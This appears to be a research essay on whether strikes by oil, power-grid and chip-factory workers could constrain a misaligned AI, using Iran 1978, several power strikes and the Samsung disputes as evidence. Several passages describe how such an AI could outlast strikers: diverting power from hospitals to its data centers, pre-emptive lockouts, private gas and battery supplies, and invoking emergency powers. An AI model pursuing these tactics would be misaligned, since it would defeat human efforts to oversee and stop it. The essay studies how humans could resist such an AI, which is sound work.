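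On October 14 soldiers and Savak officers entered the Abadan refinery and detained eight white-collar workers who had gathered to press their demands. The arrests backfired, and within four days more than 5,000 oil workers in the city were on strike. The refinery's head accepted 18 of their 74 demands, but the workers refused to go back until the humiliation ended. One spokesman complained that soldiers carried rifles into the refinery while an employee of 30 years could not bring in a match.

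Military pressure weakened the strikes only briefly. The shah installed a military-led government in November, and the strikes faded in the last two weeks of the month, but the workers were better organized by then and soon struck again. At Gachsaran and Aghajari, troops forced people to work at bayonet point, but the workers walked out anyway in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers resigned.

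Replacing the strikers was even harder. The government sent soldiers with technical training to the export terminal on Kharg Island as early as October, but exports stopped in December, so the soldiers can't have replaced many of the strikers. About 1,000 foreigners, mostly Americans, had supervised production, but an anti-American campaign drove many of them away. In *The Iranian Oil Crisis*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, Phillips (1979) doubted that they would return without guarantees of their safety.

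### Fuel for households, none for export

On December 29 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the religious opposition, asked the liberal politician Mehdi Bazargan to lead a five-man committee on the oil strikes. Its main task was to persuade the strikers to send some workers back so that Iranians would have fuel. Khomeini feared that the shah would use a fuel shortage to justify a crackdown. He also demanded that the army leave the oil fields.

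The workers were reluctant at first to agree to Khomeini's request. The new syndicate claimed that the depots held a year's worth of fuel and that the government was withholding it to turn people against the strike. This is hard to reconcile with the oil company's warning that supplies would run out in a week, though each side had a reason to exaggerate. In early January the strikers in the south agreed, on the understanding that they would stop work again if the government broke the terms.

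Gas deliveries to the city of Ahwaz were to resume on January 4. The committee then asked pipeline workers to repair and reopen the route from Abadan to Tehran, and called on four other refineries to restart. On January 18 it was still asking Abadan's employees to return to work. Phillips reports that Bazargan took much longer than expected to win over the more radical workers. National output averaged less than half of Iranians' winter needs in January and about four-fifths in February.

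This arrangement spared the strikers' families and neighbors some of the shortage. It was possible partly because oil for export and fuel for Iranian homes take different routes from the wells. The opposition was also gaining control over who received the oil. Some household fuel may still have reached the army, since both used the same depots.

Electricity would be harder to divide in this way, because data centers and hospitals often draw on the same grid. An AI that controlled distribution could use whatever power the strikers restored for its own machines and leave hospitals without any. Strikers could supply homes without supplying the AI only if they, or somebody they trusted, decided where the power went.

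### A second government

Bazargan's committee soon went beyond managing household fuel, and by late January it was overseeing almost the whole oil industry and issuing export permits, although the state still had a government and an army. Jafari calls this dual power, in which people increasingly obey a revolutionary authority that exists alongside the official one. He argues that historians have paid too little attention to how much Khomeini's new institutions owed to the oil strikes.

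The workers lost some of their independence in the process. They had local committees but no strong national organization, so Khomeini's supporters could step in to coordinate the strikes. Khomeini's supporters also set out to marginalize left-wing workers. In Ahwaz, Marxists made up 35% of the delegates elected in November. After the revolution Khomeini's supporters and their liberal allies arranged new elections, and the left's share fell to 15%.

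The new rulers then had trouble managing the oil workers too. In mid-February about 15,000 of the industry's 67,000 workers ignored Khomeini's order to return. MERIP, which publishes research on the Middle East, reported in 1980 that the oil company's managers were still spending an enormous amount of time negotiating with workers' committees. Workers who can shut off a vital supply may keep that power after they and their allies have defeated a common enemy.

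### Did the strike bring down the shah?

Jafari argues that the shah had survived months of mass demonstrations, but that the oil strikes then paralyzed the state and prepared the way for the final uprising. The timing supports this argument. On September 28, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to stay in power for another ten years. On December 26, the day exports stopped, the shah told a former prime minister by telephone, "We are melting away." Diplomats in Tehran thought the oil strike had left him little choice but to make some political move.

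But many other workers also went on strike. By early November about a million government employees had struck at some point, and 400,000 teachers and 11,000 airline employees were still on strike. In late December Tehran had a full general strike. This makes it difficult to know what the oil workers could have achieved by striking alone.

The army's loyalty was also in doubt before the worst of the fuel shortage. Time reported in early November that senior officers might not trust ordinary soldiers to attack protesters. The shah left Iran on January 16. His last government fell on February 11, after two days of armed fighting in which the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. The armed forces were short of fuel by then, but that is probably not the main reason soldiers stopped fighting for the shah.

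Time put the lost revenue at $60 million a day in the first big walkout, which fits a loss of 4.5 million barrels a day at about $13 each. From the beginning of October until the shah left, Iran produced roughly 300 million fewer barrels than it would have at September's rate. Those barrels would have been worth about $4 billion, more than twice the yearly cost of the civil service raise. But the government had canceled $7 billion of arms orders and could probably have borrowed enough to last several more months. The financial losses alone seem to have built up too slowly to explain a collapse that took less than four months.

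The fuel shortage probably hurt the shah more, because everyone could see it and it showed that he had lost control. Yet his position kept worsening in January, when the opposition was trying to ease the shortage. By then, who could restart the oil supply may have mattered more than how much oil Iranians had. Jafari argues convincingly that the strike was crucial to how quickly the monarchy fell and to who replaced it. The evidence doesn't show that an oil strike would have brought down the monarchy without the demonstrations, the other strikes and the soldiers' refusal to keep fighting.

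### An opponent that needs electricity

A misaligned AI would be much less vulnerable to some effects of such a strike. It would need money to pay its workers and suppliers, but its chips would keep running through a budget crisis as long as the power stayed on. It might not care whether the public considered its rule legitimate, although it could still depend on the loyalty of guards and officials. The most directly relevant effect of the Iranian strike is the loss of fuel to power stations, and the evidence for it is two closures near one city.

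Iran's foreign customers are a useful comparison because they too lost a supply without losing power at home. Other producers, led by Saudi Arabia, had more than 3 million barrels a day of spare capacity, and the world's net loss was about 4–5% of its oil. Israel normally bought around 70% of its oil from Iran, but its officials said it was in no danger of running out. The southern Soviet Union had a more immediate problem, because the strike shut down the pipeline that brought it 10 billion cubic meters of Iranian gas a year. An AI with data centers in many countries might cope with a national strike as most oil importers did, by relying on supplies from elsewhere, but a data center that depended on one pipeline would be more exposed.

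The oil supply also recovered fairly quickly. Phillips found that the workers had shut the facilities down in an orderly way, without major sabotage, but had probably neglected maintenance. Iran averaged 3.8 million barrels a day in April, the second full month after the strikes ended, although experts had thought it would need three months to reach 3 million without its foreign supervisors. An AI that broke a strike or reached a settlement could expect a similar recovery.

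The oil strikes lasted 160 days, from September 10 to February 17. If every chip factory in the world stopped for that long, an AI that lost between a seventh and a fifth of its chips to wear each year would end up with only about 6–9% fewer chips.

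## What happens when the people who run power plants and grids walk out?

Strikes by power workers have blacked out whole countries within hours, while other large stoppages have hardly affected customers. In Northern Ireland in 1974, power workers had cut the electricity supply by 40% before lunchtime was over on the first day of a strike. In New York in 2012, the utility Con Edison locked out about 8,000 workers for most of July, but said it restored power after faults faster than in the previous two summers.

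Unlike coal miners, power plant and grid workers could affect supply at once. Whether they did depended on what kind of plant they ran, how much spare capacity the grid had, whether anyone else could do their jobs, and whether they lowered output themselves or merely stayed away.

| Dispute | First effect on supply | Deepest effect | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, May 1974 | First morning | Output down by two-thirds | 14 days | Government resigned |
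| South Africa, June–July 2022 | Within a week | 2.7 GW lost, on a grid already short of power | About 2 weeks | Pay rise of 7% |
| Nigeria, June 2024 | Within hours | Whole national grid | Under 2 days | Unions suspended the strike for talks |
| Guadeloupe, September–December 2024 | First evening | Whole archipelago, for up to 39 hours | 80 days | Settlement |
| New York, July 2012 (lockout) | No clear effect | No clear effect | 26 days | Governor brokered a deal |
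| France, March 2023 | Output fell the same day | No customer lost power | 1 day | Strikers' demand failed |

### Power cuts on the first day

The Ulster Workers' Council, a Protestant group, organized the strike in Northern Ireland to bring down a new government in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. Few people supported the strike at first. Anderson (1994), in *Fourteen May Days*, reports that the great majority of workers turned up as usual on the morning of May 15, and that the council had succeeded only in the power stations. By lunchtime the electricity supply was down to 60% of normal. Factories without power sent their workers home, and paramilitary groups frightened many others into leaving, so Anderson thinks much of what followed was a lockout, not a strike. It is unclear how many power workers took part, but they must have been few compared with the workers sent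 home for lack of power.

The day before, a politician on the strikers' side had told the Northern Ireland Assembly that the grid normally supplied about 725 MW and that the power workers meant to cut this to about 400 MW. Roughly two-thirds of the normal supply, or about 480 MW, went to homes, farms, hospitals and drainage, so even closing every factory would not have made up for the planned cut. By the sixth day, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, generation had fallen to about a third of normal, or roughly 240 MW, which was about half of what users outside industry needed.

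The same politician said that any hardship would be the fault of the minister who had to share out the remaining power. Anderson writes that by the end of the strike, a large proportion of Protestants blamed the government. If an AI controlled distribution, it would take over the minister's job, and people might blame it for the hardship.

Nobody managed to replace the strikers. Managers and power station technicians opposed the strike, but on the fourth day ministers learned that the army could not run the stations on its own. The government resigned on the 14th day, and people began returning to work the next morning.

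The organizers had timed the strike partly around electricity demand. Billy Kelly, who led the power workers, had warned that if they didn't strike in the spring, they would have to wait until October or November, when the evenings would be dark again.

Nigeria's grid went down even faster. Two union federations called an indefinite national strike over the minimum wage, starting Monday, June 3, 2024. DW's *Nigeria* (2024) puts the nationwide shutdown at 2:19 that morning. Generation fell 99%, from 2,806 MW at midnight to 28 MW by 6 a.m., according to News Central's *Labour Unions Shut Down Nigeria's National Grid* (2024).

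The Transmission Company of Nigeria, which runs the grid, accused the electricity workers' union of deliberately shutting it down and beating staff who resisted. The union's president replied that the union had only withdrawn its members, as The Beat 97's *National grid restored after strike suspension* reports. If he is right, a walkout alone can bring down a national grid before dawn. The company's account seems more likely, because the grid collapsed only about an hour after the first reported trouble, and most power equipment will run longer than that unattended. But Nigeria's grid often fails without a strike, so it may need closer attention than most.

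Ngutjinazo and Shemang (2024) report in *Nigeria* that the unions suspended the strike on Tuesday so that wage talks could continue. The same day, the electricity union's president told BusinessDay that the grid was working again.

An earlier Nigerian strike better shows how quickly a grid can recover. On August 17, 2022, capacity dropped from 4,100 MW in the early morning to zero by 5 p.m. (SweetCrude Reports, 2022). After the union suspended the strike, the grid was at 1,254 MW at 6 a.m. the next day and 4,165 MW at 4 p.m., according to Nigerian Tribune's *National grid restored with over 4,000MW*. Output was back to its usual level about a day after it reached zero. An AI whose data centers had a day or two of backup fuel might keep running through such a strike.

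Nigerian grid workers struck again, apparently in the autumn of 2025. The dispute ended after emergency talks in Abuja, with a memorandum promising that no worker would suffer for taking part, according to Radio Nigeria Lagos' *Electricity Strike Suspended, Afam 2 Boosts Grid 180MW*.

### Grids with little to spare

Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, was already short of power when its workers began to walk out in June 2022. The strike was illegal because Eskom counts as an essential service, whose employees may not take industrial action (Daily Maverick, 2022). Wage talks broke down on June 22, and within two days Eskom had reported protests at nine power stations and other sites, according to the Mail & Guardian.

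South Africa measures load shedding in stages, and each stage cuts about 5% of the load in an area. Eskom was at stage 2 as the protests spread. On June 28 it went from stage 4 to stage 6, which cuts about 30% of the load and had last been used in 2019.

Estimates of how many people stopped work differ widely. The government later counted 2,186 strikers, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Question for Written Reply* (2022). Eskom said during the strike that up to 90% of staff could not or did not report for duty, according to SAnews' *Eskom workers expected back at work* (2022). The higher figure presumably describes the worst-affected power stations, and it includes people who wanted to work but were afraid to. An operator has to manage without them too, so a count of strikers can understate how many people are missing.

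Eskom's chief executive, André de Ruyter, blamed the strike for three of the six stages. According to TechCentral, he told reporters that the strike had made 2.7 GW unavailable, while unplanned outages stood at 13.6 GW. Even if the strike caused all of the 2.7 GW loss, that was at most a fifth of the unplanned outages. The unions denied that the strike had caused the deeper cuts at all, though Daily Maverick suggested that few people believed them.

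A fairly small loss did so much harm because Eskom had almost nothing left to replace it with. By July 1 its reserves, pumped-storage dams and gas turbines, were running low. By coincidence, a fallen pylon in Mozambique had also cut off 600 MW of imports, and one of the country's two nuclear reactors was down for refueling.

The main unions told their members to return to work on June 28, but three days later De Ruyter said the strike was continuing. It ended in early July, when Eskom agreed to a 7% raise and a larger housing allowance.

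Guadeloupe, a French archipelago in the Caribbean with about 380,000 people, has no connection to another country's grid, so it can't import electricity in an emergency (RNZ, *Guadeloupe entirely without power, authorities blame striking workers*, 2024). Workers at its largest power station, an oil-fired plant at Pointe Jarry, went on strike over pay and leave on September 16, 2024, and 24,000 homes lost power that evening. Within days, rotating cuts had reached as many as 115,000 homes, half of the total (Albéri, *Grève à EDF PEI et coupures*, 2024).

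Guadeloupe's other plants had enough capacity in total, but probably too little of it was available after dark to meet evening demand, which would explain why the cuts began at 6:40 p.m. *Bilan de l'énergie* (2025), from the Observatoire régional de l'énergie et du climat, lists 583.5 MW of capacity, of which Pointe Jarry had 211 MW and solar and wind had 157 MW. After dark on a calm evening, the remaining plants could have supplied about 210 MW if all of them had been working, and the geothermal and biomass plants were less available than usual in 2024. The islands generated 1,691 GWh that year, an average of about 193 MW, and evening demand is normally well above the average.

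On October 25 strikers shut the station down completely, and all of Guadeloupe lost power. The blackout lasted nearly 24 hours according to the Associated Press's *French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe orders a curfew*, and 39 hours according to *Fin de grève à EDF PEI* (Albéri, 2024). Both may be right, because customers got power back at different times. By Saturday morning some 160,000 had it again, while 70,000 were still without it. Looters broke into 13 shops in the city of Pointe-à-Pitre.

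The prefect, who represents the French state, then ordered staff to work so that the station could restart, which he had not done during more than five weeks of rotating cuts. A judge barred three workers from sensitive parts of the station for three months but rejected the company's claims against the union. The strike lasted until December 5, and the union settled without winning its demand on paid leave. It was the plant's second long strike in two years, after one from December 2022 to February 2023, according to a ministerial reply in the Assemblée nationale.

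An 80-day strike at Guadeloupe's largest power plant caused weeks of misery but made little difference to the total electricity generated in 2024, which was 1.4% higher than in 2023. An AI in charge of the rotating power cuts would probably have run short of electricity only during the October blackout.

### Stoppages that cut nobody off

Con Edison's 2012 dispute in New York was a lockout, so the company chose the date. It sent its workers home on July 1 because their union would not promise to give notice of a strike. *Profiles of significant collective bargaining disputes of 2012* (Ashack, 2013) counts 8,000 workers, while *The Consolidated Edison Lockout* (Parrott, 2012) gives 8,500. John Miksad, a senior executive, compared a walkout without notice to a flight crew leaving the cockpit in midair.

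Con Edison had drawn up its contingency plan a year earlier. It moved more than half of its managers to essential field work, according to its *Union Contract Negotiations*. With retired managers and contractors, it had about 5,000 replacements. Miksad said at a hearing that about 1,000 of them were supervisors who had come up through the ranks (Bussanich, 2012, *Con Edison Says Operations Are Running Safely*). Some of the others had taken only a three-day refresher course.

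The replacements made up for much of the gap in numbers by working 12-hour days, six or seven days a week. If all 5,000 worked 72 hours a week, they put in 360,000 hours, more than the 320,000 that 8,000 people work in a normal 40-hour week.

Miksad testified that Con Edison had dealt with 764 power cuts since July 1, affecting about 50,000 people, and had restored power in 2.5 hours on average. The average was 4.9 hours in the same weeks of 2011 and 3.7 hours in 2010. The union's president called his testimony false and said the replacements were only bandaging the network. Even if the figures are accurate, they overstate how well the replacements did, because the company had put aside other work to concentrate on emergencies.

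The lockout also provides little evidence about power stations. Con Edison mainly delivers electricity that other companies generate, and a network of cables needs repairs more than constant operation. The dispute ended on July 26, when Governor Andrew Cuomo brokered a deal as a severe storm approached, so the replacements never had to handle that storm on their own.

French power workers removed far more generation in March 2023, and no customer lost power. During a one-day protest against a pension reform, nearly 48% of the staff of EDF, the national electricity company, stopped work. Albéri writes that output fell by the equivalent of about 15 nuclear reactors, but the grid operator kept the reductions within strict limits. France also has many other plants and large connections to its neighbors. Workers at an EDF subsidiary's plant in Guadeloupe did cause a blackout, but the grid there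 is small and isolated.

No strike in these six disputes clearly caused a national blackout just because workers stayed away. In Northern Ireland and Guadeloupe the strikers lowered output themselves, and in Nigeria they probably did too. The Eskom strike came closest, but it only deepened power cuts that had already begun, and managers also accused strikers of interfering with operations.

Shutting down a power station without damaging it is not sabotage, but it is harder and riskier for strikers than going home. They have to be inside with access to the controls, and they may face criminal charges. An AI that expected a strike could lock the workers out first, as Con Edison did.

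### The smallest crew that can keep a plant running

A power plant may employ hundreds of people, but it needs only a few of them in the control room at any moment. The rules are clearest for American nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift since 1983, according to NRC guidance on staffing. An older NRC document includes a minimum crew table for one reactor, which lists six positions per shift, from the shift supervisor to a technical adviser. The plant can leave some of them empty when the reactor is in cold shutdown.

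Filling six positions on two 12-hour shifts a day takes 84 individual shifts a week. At 42 hours a week, each person covers three and a half shifts, so the plant needs 24 people. At the 72 hours that Con Edison's replacements worked, it needs 14. If 100 people at the plant were qualified, including managers, it could still fill every position with 76 of them on strike, or 86 if the rest accepted 72-hour weeks. A strike by operators therefore has to be almost unanimous to leave the plant short of staff.

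The NRC plans for nuclear plants to keep running through strikes. Under its *Contingency Plans for Licensee Strikes or Lockouts*, inspectors check before a stoppage that the plant will have the minimum number of qualified people and stay secure. A second NRC procedure has inspectors repeat a set of inspections every week during the dispute, and recommends round-the-clock inspection while replacement operators take over. Afterward, *Resumption of Normal Operations After a Strike/Lockout* has inspectors make sure that returning strikers are still qualified and fit for the job. The NRC (2014) revised these procedures with lessons from strikes in its Region 1, which covers the northeastern United States.

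A nuclear plant that cannot fill its minimum crew has to shut down, and replacements are hard to find because an operator's license covers only particular reactors. Even if a misaligned AI didn't care about licenses, it would still need people who knew that reactor, and most of them would be on strike.

Grid control rooms also need very few people. In the spring of 2020, the operator of New York State's grid had a few dozen volunteers live beside its control rooms for weeks so that the coronavirus could not leave them unstaffed. The grid ran normally, so a small, willing crew can evidently run a control room for a long time.

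But everyone else in New York's power system was still at work that spring. Line crews repaired storm damage, plant operators followed the control room's instructions, and others delivered food to the volunteers. In Northern Ireland, the government had soldiers and the support of many managers but could not find enough people with the right skills. Few people are needed, but a government or an AI cannot easily replace them.

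### Plants that can run almost alone

How long a power plant can run without its usual workers depends largely on its type. Wind turbines and solar panels need nobody at the controls from hour to hour, and most would run for weeks without staff, though a turbine or an inverter would fail now and then. A hydroelectric plant can also run for weeks with a handful of people, as long as its reservoir holds water.

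A few operators can keep a gas plant running for weeks if nothing important breaks, because its fuel arrives by pipe and burns without leaving ash. The fuel would stop only if the people who run the pipelines also went on strike.

Coal plants need many more workers, because people have to unload the coal, move it from the yard, clear blockages and take away the ash every day. Eskom burns mostly coal, which may be one reason absences hurt it within a week.

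A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, so a strike by fuel suppliers' workers would hardly threaten it, but it needs a qualified crew and armed guards at all times. If they left, the safe course would be to shut the reactor down, but it would still need people and electricity to keep the fuel cool.

A grid needs a mixture of these plants, and those that run best without people mostly cannot adjust their output to demand. In Guadeloupe, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants made up 168 MW, or 29% of capacity. If everyone at every plant had gone home, these would have been the most likely to keep running, but they could not have met demand after sunset. The islands' one grid battery could supply only 5 MW for half an hour.

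Large reservoirs, batteries or gas turbines beside a data center would solve much of this problem, and some AI companies have already installed such turbines. An AI preparing for a strike might therefore build its own gas, solar and battery supply instead of trying to keep a whole country's coal plants running. Plants that can be run remotely would suit it even better.

### Weeks without repairs

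Con Edison kept up its emergency service during the lockout partly by putting off other work. Parrott found from the company's filing that it had suspended major projects on its transmission lines and substations, as well as some gas main replacements and some gas leak repairs. It normally had 10 to 14 vehicles patrolling the streets for stray voltage, which can electrocute people, but only one during the lockout.

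One of its managers told a reporter, "As long as nothing major happens, we can maintain the system," but added that the heat would take a greater toll the longer the lockout went on.

The repair times that Miksad cited could not have revealed this kind of damage. The New York Public Service Commission explains in a reliability report that the length of power cuts depends partly on the size of the workforce, whereas some policies take several years to have their full effect on how often cuts happen. A company that sends all its workers to emergencies can restore power quickly for a month while faults build up that cause problems later.

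Eskom had less room to do this. As its workers returned, and again after the pay deal, it warned that the two-week strike had forced it to postpone maintenance and that the backlog would take time to clear, according to SAnews. Its chief operating officer expected the system to be less reliable because of the way Eskom had run it during the crisis. Unplanned outages, many of them breakdowns at old and poorly maintained plants, were already taking at least four times as much capacity offline as the strike was.

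A simple model shows why the effect grows. Suppose that each generating unit on a grid breaks down once in every 20 weeks of running, on average, and takes a week to repair. About 95% of the units are then working at any time (20 / 21). If all repairs stop, the share still working after *t* weeks is

0.95 × e^(−*t*/20).

That leaves 78% of units available after four weeks, 52% after 12 weeks and 26% after half a year. A grid that needed 80% of its units would run short after about three and a half weeks.

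If a reduced crew keeps making repairs but takes four weeks over each instead of one, the share of working units falls to 83% (20 / 24) and stays there, so the same grid never runs short. Real machines would break down more often as they missed inspections, and a reduced crew might be unable to fix the worst faults. The grid would probably run short eventually, but the strikers might have to hold out for many months.

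## Could chip factory workers cut off the supply of new AI chips?

Chip factory workers could in principle cut off the supply of new AI chips, but an AI would keep all the chips it already had. If every factory stopped deliveries for six months, the world's AI computing power would not fall, but it would end up at about 62% of what it would have been without the strike. No strike has come close to stopping deliveries on that scale. The best evidence comes from Samsung Electronics in South Korea, the world's largest maker of memory chips. Its workers struck in 2024 with little effect, then threatened a far larger strike in 2026 and won a share of the profits without carrying it out.

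Nvidia's AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Gioino (2026) notes in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* that only Samsung, its Korean rival SK hynix and the American company Micron make HBM. Samsung also makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, and manufactures processors designed by other companies.

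### A small strike and a large threat

Samsung long resisted unions, and its workers first went on strike in July 2024. The union hoped to disrupt production and counted 6,540 participants on the first day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Union Aiming for 'Production Disruption' Becomes a Variable*. But the chip division had about 70,000 employees, and its factories reportedly kept running around the clock. With fewer than one in ten on strike, Samsung could presumably cover for the strikers.

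The AI boom then raised Samsung's operating profit to 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, eight times what it had been a year earlier. SK hynix had already promised to give its staff 10% of its operating profit every year for a decade. Samsung's unions asked for 15%, and for an end to a rule that capped bonuses at half of a worker's salary.

*Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (Turki, 2026) reports that about 40,000 workers rallied at the factory complex in Pyeongtaek on April 23. Many of them then skipped the night shift. The union said that production that night fell by 58.1% in contract chipmaking and 18.4% in memory. Samsung declined to comment, according to *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026), so the figures come only from the union.

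TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) explains that the figures track how many wafers moved from one step to the next, not how many chips were finished, and a wafer that waits a few hours may still become a good chip. Samsung runs three shifts a day, so if the other two ran normally, the day's wafer movements fell by about 6% in memory and 19% in contract chipmaking.

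Memory factories probably held up better because they make a few standard products in huge numbers. Contract factories handle dozens or hundreds of designs at once, and Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* says that skilled people have to step in at many points. Turnout may also explain some of the gap, because Samsung's contract business was losing money and its workers had reason to fear missing out on the bonuses.

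The unions planned to strike for 18 days, from May 21 to June 7. Forecasts of the damage varied enormously.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| Analysts quoted in Korean media | Loss of 3–4% of the world's DRAM and 2–3% of its NAND (storage memory) |
| TrendForce, a market research firm | DRAM and NAND production largely at full capacity |
| Observers quoted by Chosun Biz | Less than 1 trillion won off quarterly revenue if memory production slowed by 5% |
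| JPMorgan | More than 4 trillion won of lost revenue |
| The union | Losses of up to 30 trillion won |
| Prime Minister Kim Min-seok | Economic damage of up to 100 trillion won |

The DRAM forecast could mean two different things. Samsung had 36% of the DRAM market at the end of 2025. If the analysts meant 3–4% of the world's production during the strike, they expected Samsung to lose about a tenth of its output. If they meant 3–4% of the world's production for the whole quarter, they expected Samsung to lose about half its output for 18 days, because even a complete stop would have cut that quarter's production by only 7% (36% × 18 / 91).

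TrendForce's *ADATA Sees Samsung Strike Boosting Memory Prices* (2026) gives the firm's own, milder forecast that any damage would fall mainly outside memory, because wafer-processing factories are heavily automated. That looks a little optimistic after an 18% fall in a single night, although Samsung would have had more time to prepare for a strike announced weeks ahead.

The lowest financial estimate is hard to believe. TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) reports that the estimate was based on quarterly sales of around 23 trillion won, less than half the profit Samsung had just announced. The highest estimate is for a complete shutdown, which few people in the industry expected.

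### Slowing the factories before anyone walked out

Samsung began cutting production on May 14, a week before the strike was due to start. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026) describes a "warm-down," in which a company gradually slows its machines because a sudden stop can ruin the wafers inside them. Samsung reportedly fed about 30% fewer new wafers than usual into some lines (Financial News, 2026).

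Staff also removed about 15,000 containers, holding roughly 360,000 wafers, from the automated transport system at Pyeongtaek. Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside* says they did this so the wafers wouldn't get trapped if the system stopped. The threat of a strike was therefore enough to reduce output.

But Samsung made its cuts unevenly, shifting production toward HBM and the other advanced chips that AI companies most wanted. Phone and computer makers would probably have felt the shortage first, and Apple and HP had already asked Samsung what to expect. An AI that ran a chipmaker would have even more reason to put its own supplies first, much as an AI that controlled a power grid could keep data centers running while homes lost power.

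Samsung and its union reached a deal on the evening of May 20, hours before the strike was due to start. RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026) reports that nearly 48,000 members were ready to walk out, and that the labor minister stepped in to mediate after talks broke down earlier that day. Samsung agreed to put 10.5% of its chip profits into special bonuses. Members ratified the deal by 46,141 votes to 16,474, on a turnout of 95.5%, according to Financial News' *Path opened for bonuses of up to 600 million won* (2026).

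Samsung was able to end the dispute by paying bonuses because the workers wanted money. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) puts this year's bonuses at about $370,000 each for more than 60% of the workforce. An AI that controlled the company could make the same offer, but it might not persuade workers who were striking because an AI was in control.

The dispute left Samsung's unions divided, which may make the next big strike there harder to organize. So many workers left the largest union that it reportedly lost its majority status within weeks (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). By November, labor officials were talking about a sixth union at the company (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*).

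The deal encouraged workers elsewhere in South Korea. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes unions in the car and heavy industries demanding a bigger share of profits and, in some cases, protection against losing their jobs to AI.

### The Suwon court order

South Korea's Trade Union and Labor Relations Adjustment Act requires work that prevents damage to equipment, or the spoiling of materials and products, to continue as normal during a strike. Strikers also may not interrupt the upkeep of safety facilities. People who break either rule can face a year in prison, according to an English text of the law with amendments up to 2010, published by KLRI, a Korean legal research institute.

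Samsung asked the Suwon District Court to apply these rules to its chip factories, and on May 18 the court granted part of the request. It ordered the unions to keep normal staffing for safety systems such as exhaust and drainage, and for work that protects machines and wafers. Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* reports that the court also barred the main union from occupying key facilities but refused to stop it from urging members to strike.

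A union would owe Samsung 100 million won (about $66,000) for each day of disobedience, and its leaders would owe 10 million won each. Split among 48,000 strikers, the union's fine would be roughly 2,000 won ($1.40) per person per day. The threat of prison was probably the stronger deterrent.

Samsung had argued in court that about 7,000 of the chip division's 78,000 employees, or 9%, had to keep working as normal. The unions had countered that weekend staffing would be enough.

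The court defined normal staffing as that of "ordinary weekdays or weekends/holidays," and the union took this to mean that it could keep a smaller weekend crew all week. The union said the order did not hinder the strike at all (Kim, *'Maintain normal levels' in court ruling*, 2026). Samsung called this a distortion. It read the order as requiring weekday staffing on weekdays and weekend staffing only on weekends (Asia Business Daily, *Samsung Labor and Management Clash Over Court Injunction Interpretation*, 2026). Samsung's reading seems more natural, but the deal came before anyone could test it.

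On May 19, the day after the ruling, Samsung told the unions that it needed 7,087 people a day. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026) breaks this down into 2,396 for safety and 4,691 for protecting equipment and products.

The order might not have kept many strikers at work under either reading. If 48,000 of the 78,000 had walked out, 30,000 would have remained, more than four times the number Samsung wanted. The main union answered Samsung's notice by asking it to use non-members first. How much this would have helped depends on whether enough of them knew how to look after the machines, and we can't tell that from the totals.

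Workers striking against an AI might choose to keep the protective crew in place so that people could restart the factory once they had regained control. But if the strike failed, the AI would also have a factory that could be restarted.

### Emergency powers

The government could also have stopped the strike. Under a power called emergency adjustment, the labor minister can suspend a strike that is likely to harm the national economy or endanger daily life. The strikers must then return to work at once and may not strike for 30 days. During that time a state commission tries to mediate, and if mediation fails, it can impose a settlement that has the force of a collective agreement.

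Kim Min-seok said on May 17 that the government would have to consider this power if the strike threatened the economy. Governments have used it only four times since 1963, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority*. The two sides settled right after it was used in a shipyard dispute in 1969 and a Hyundai group dispute in 1993. The commission imposed terms in two airline pilots' strikes in 2005. The International Labour Organization has repeatedly recommended that South Korea abolish the power, and both national union federations promised to support the Samsung workers against it.

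Past governments usually waited until a strike had lasted several days before intervening, according to Financial News' *Estimated losses of up to 100 trillion won* (2026). By then, a chip factory might already need weeks to recover. This may be why, before the Samsung strike began, ministers raised the possibility of intervening.

The Act also bars employers from locking workers out before they have started to strike, so Samsung could not have copied Con Edison's lockout. Ordinary companies can't bring in outsiders to do strikers' jobs either, but electricity companies may replace up to half of their strikers, and their unions must keep a minimum service running. On paper, South Korean chip workers can disrupt their industry more freely than power workers can.

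An AI that controlled the government could use emergency adjustment against the strikers and ignore the limits on employers. But it would still need the workers to obey, and they might refuse. Iranian oil workers walked out in 1978 even where troops had forced them to work.

### Why a fab takes weeks to restart

Korean media expected Samsung to need two to three weeks after the strike to get its lines running normally. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* attributes the estimate to KB Securities analyst Kim Dong-won. Others expected at least a month.

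The chipmaker NXP says it normally takes a week to idle one of its two factories in Austin, Texas, for planned maintenance, and another two weeks to restart it. In February 2021 a winter storm forced it to shut both without that preparation. Once the power came back, staff had to make the buildings safe, test just under 1,000 machines in each factory and check them for particles a thousandth of the width of a hair. Each machine took days to power up and several more days to prepare for production. Safety checks were still going on a month after the shutdown.

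The storm burst pipes and destroyed air handling units, which an orderly strike would not do. But a strike could have similar effects on the wafers. Some are ruined if they don't reach the next step within a time limit, and after a long stop engineers run test wafers through each machine before processing real ones.

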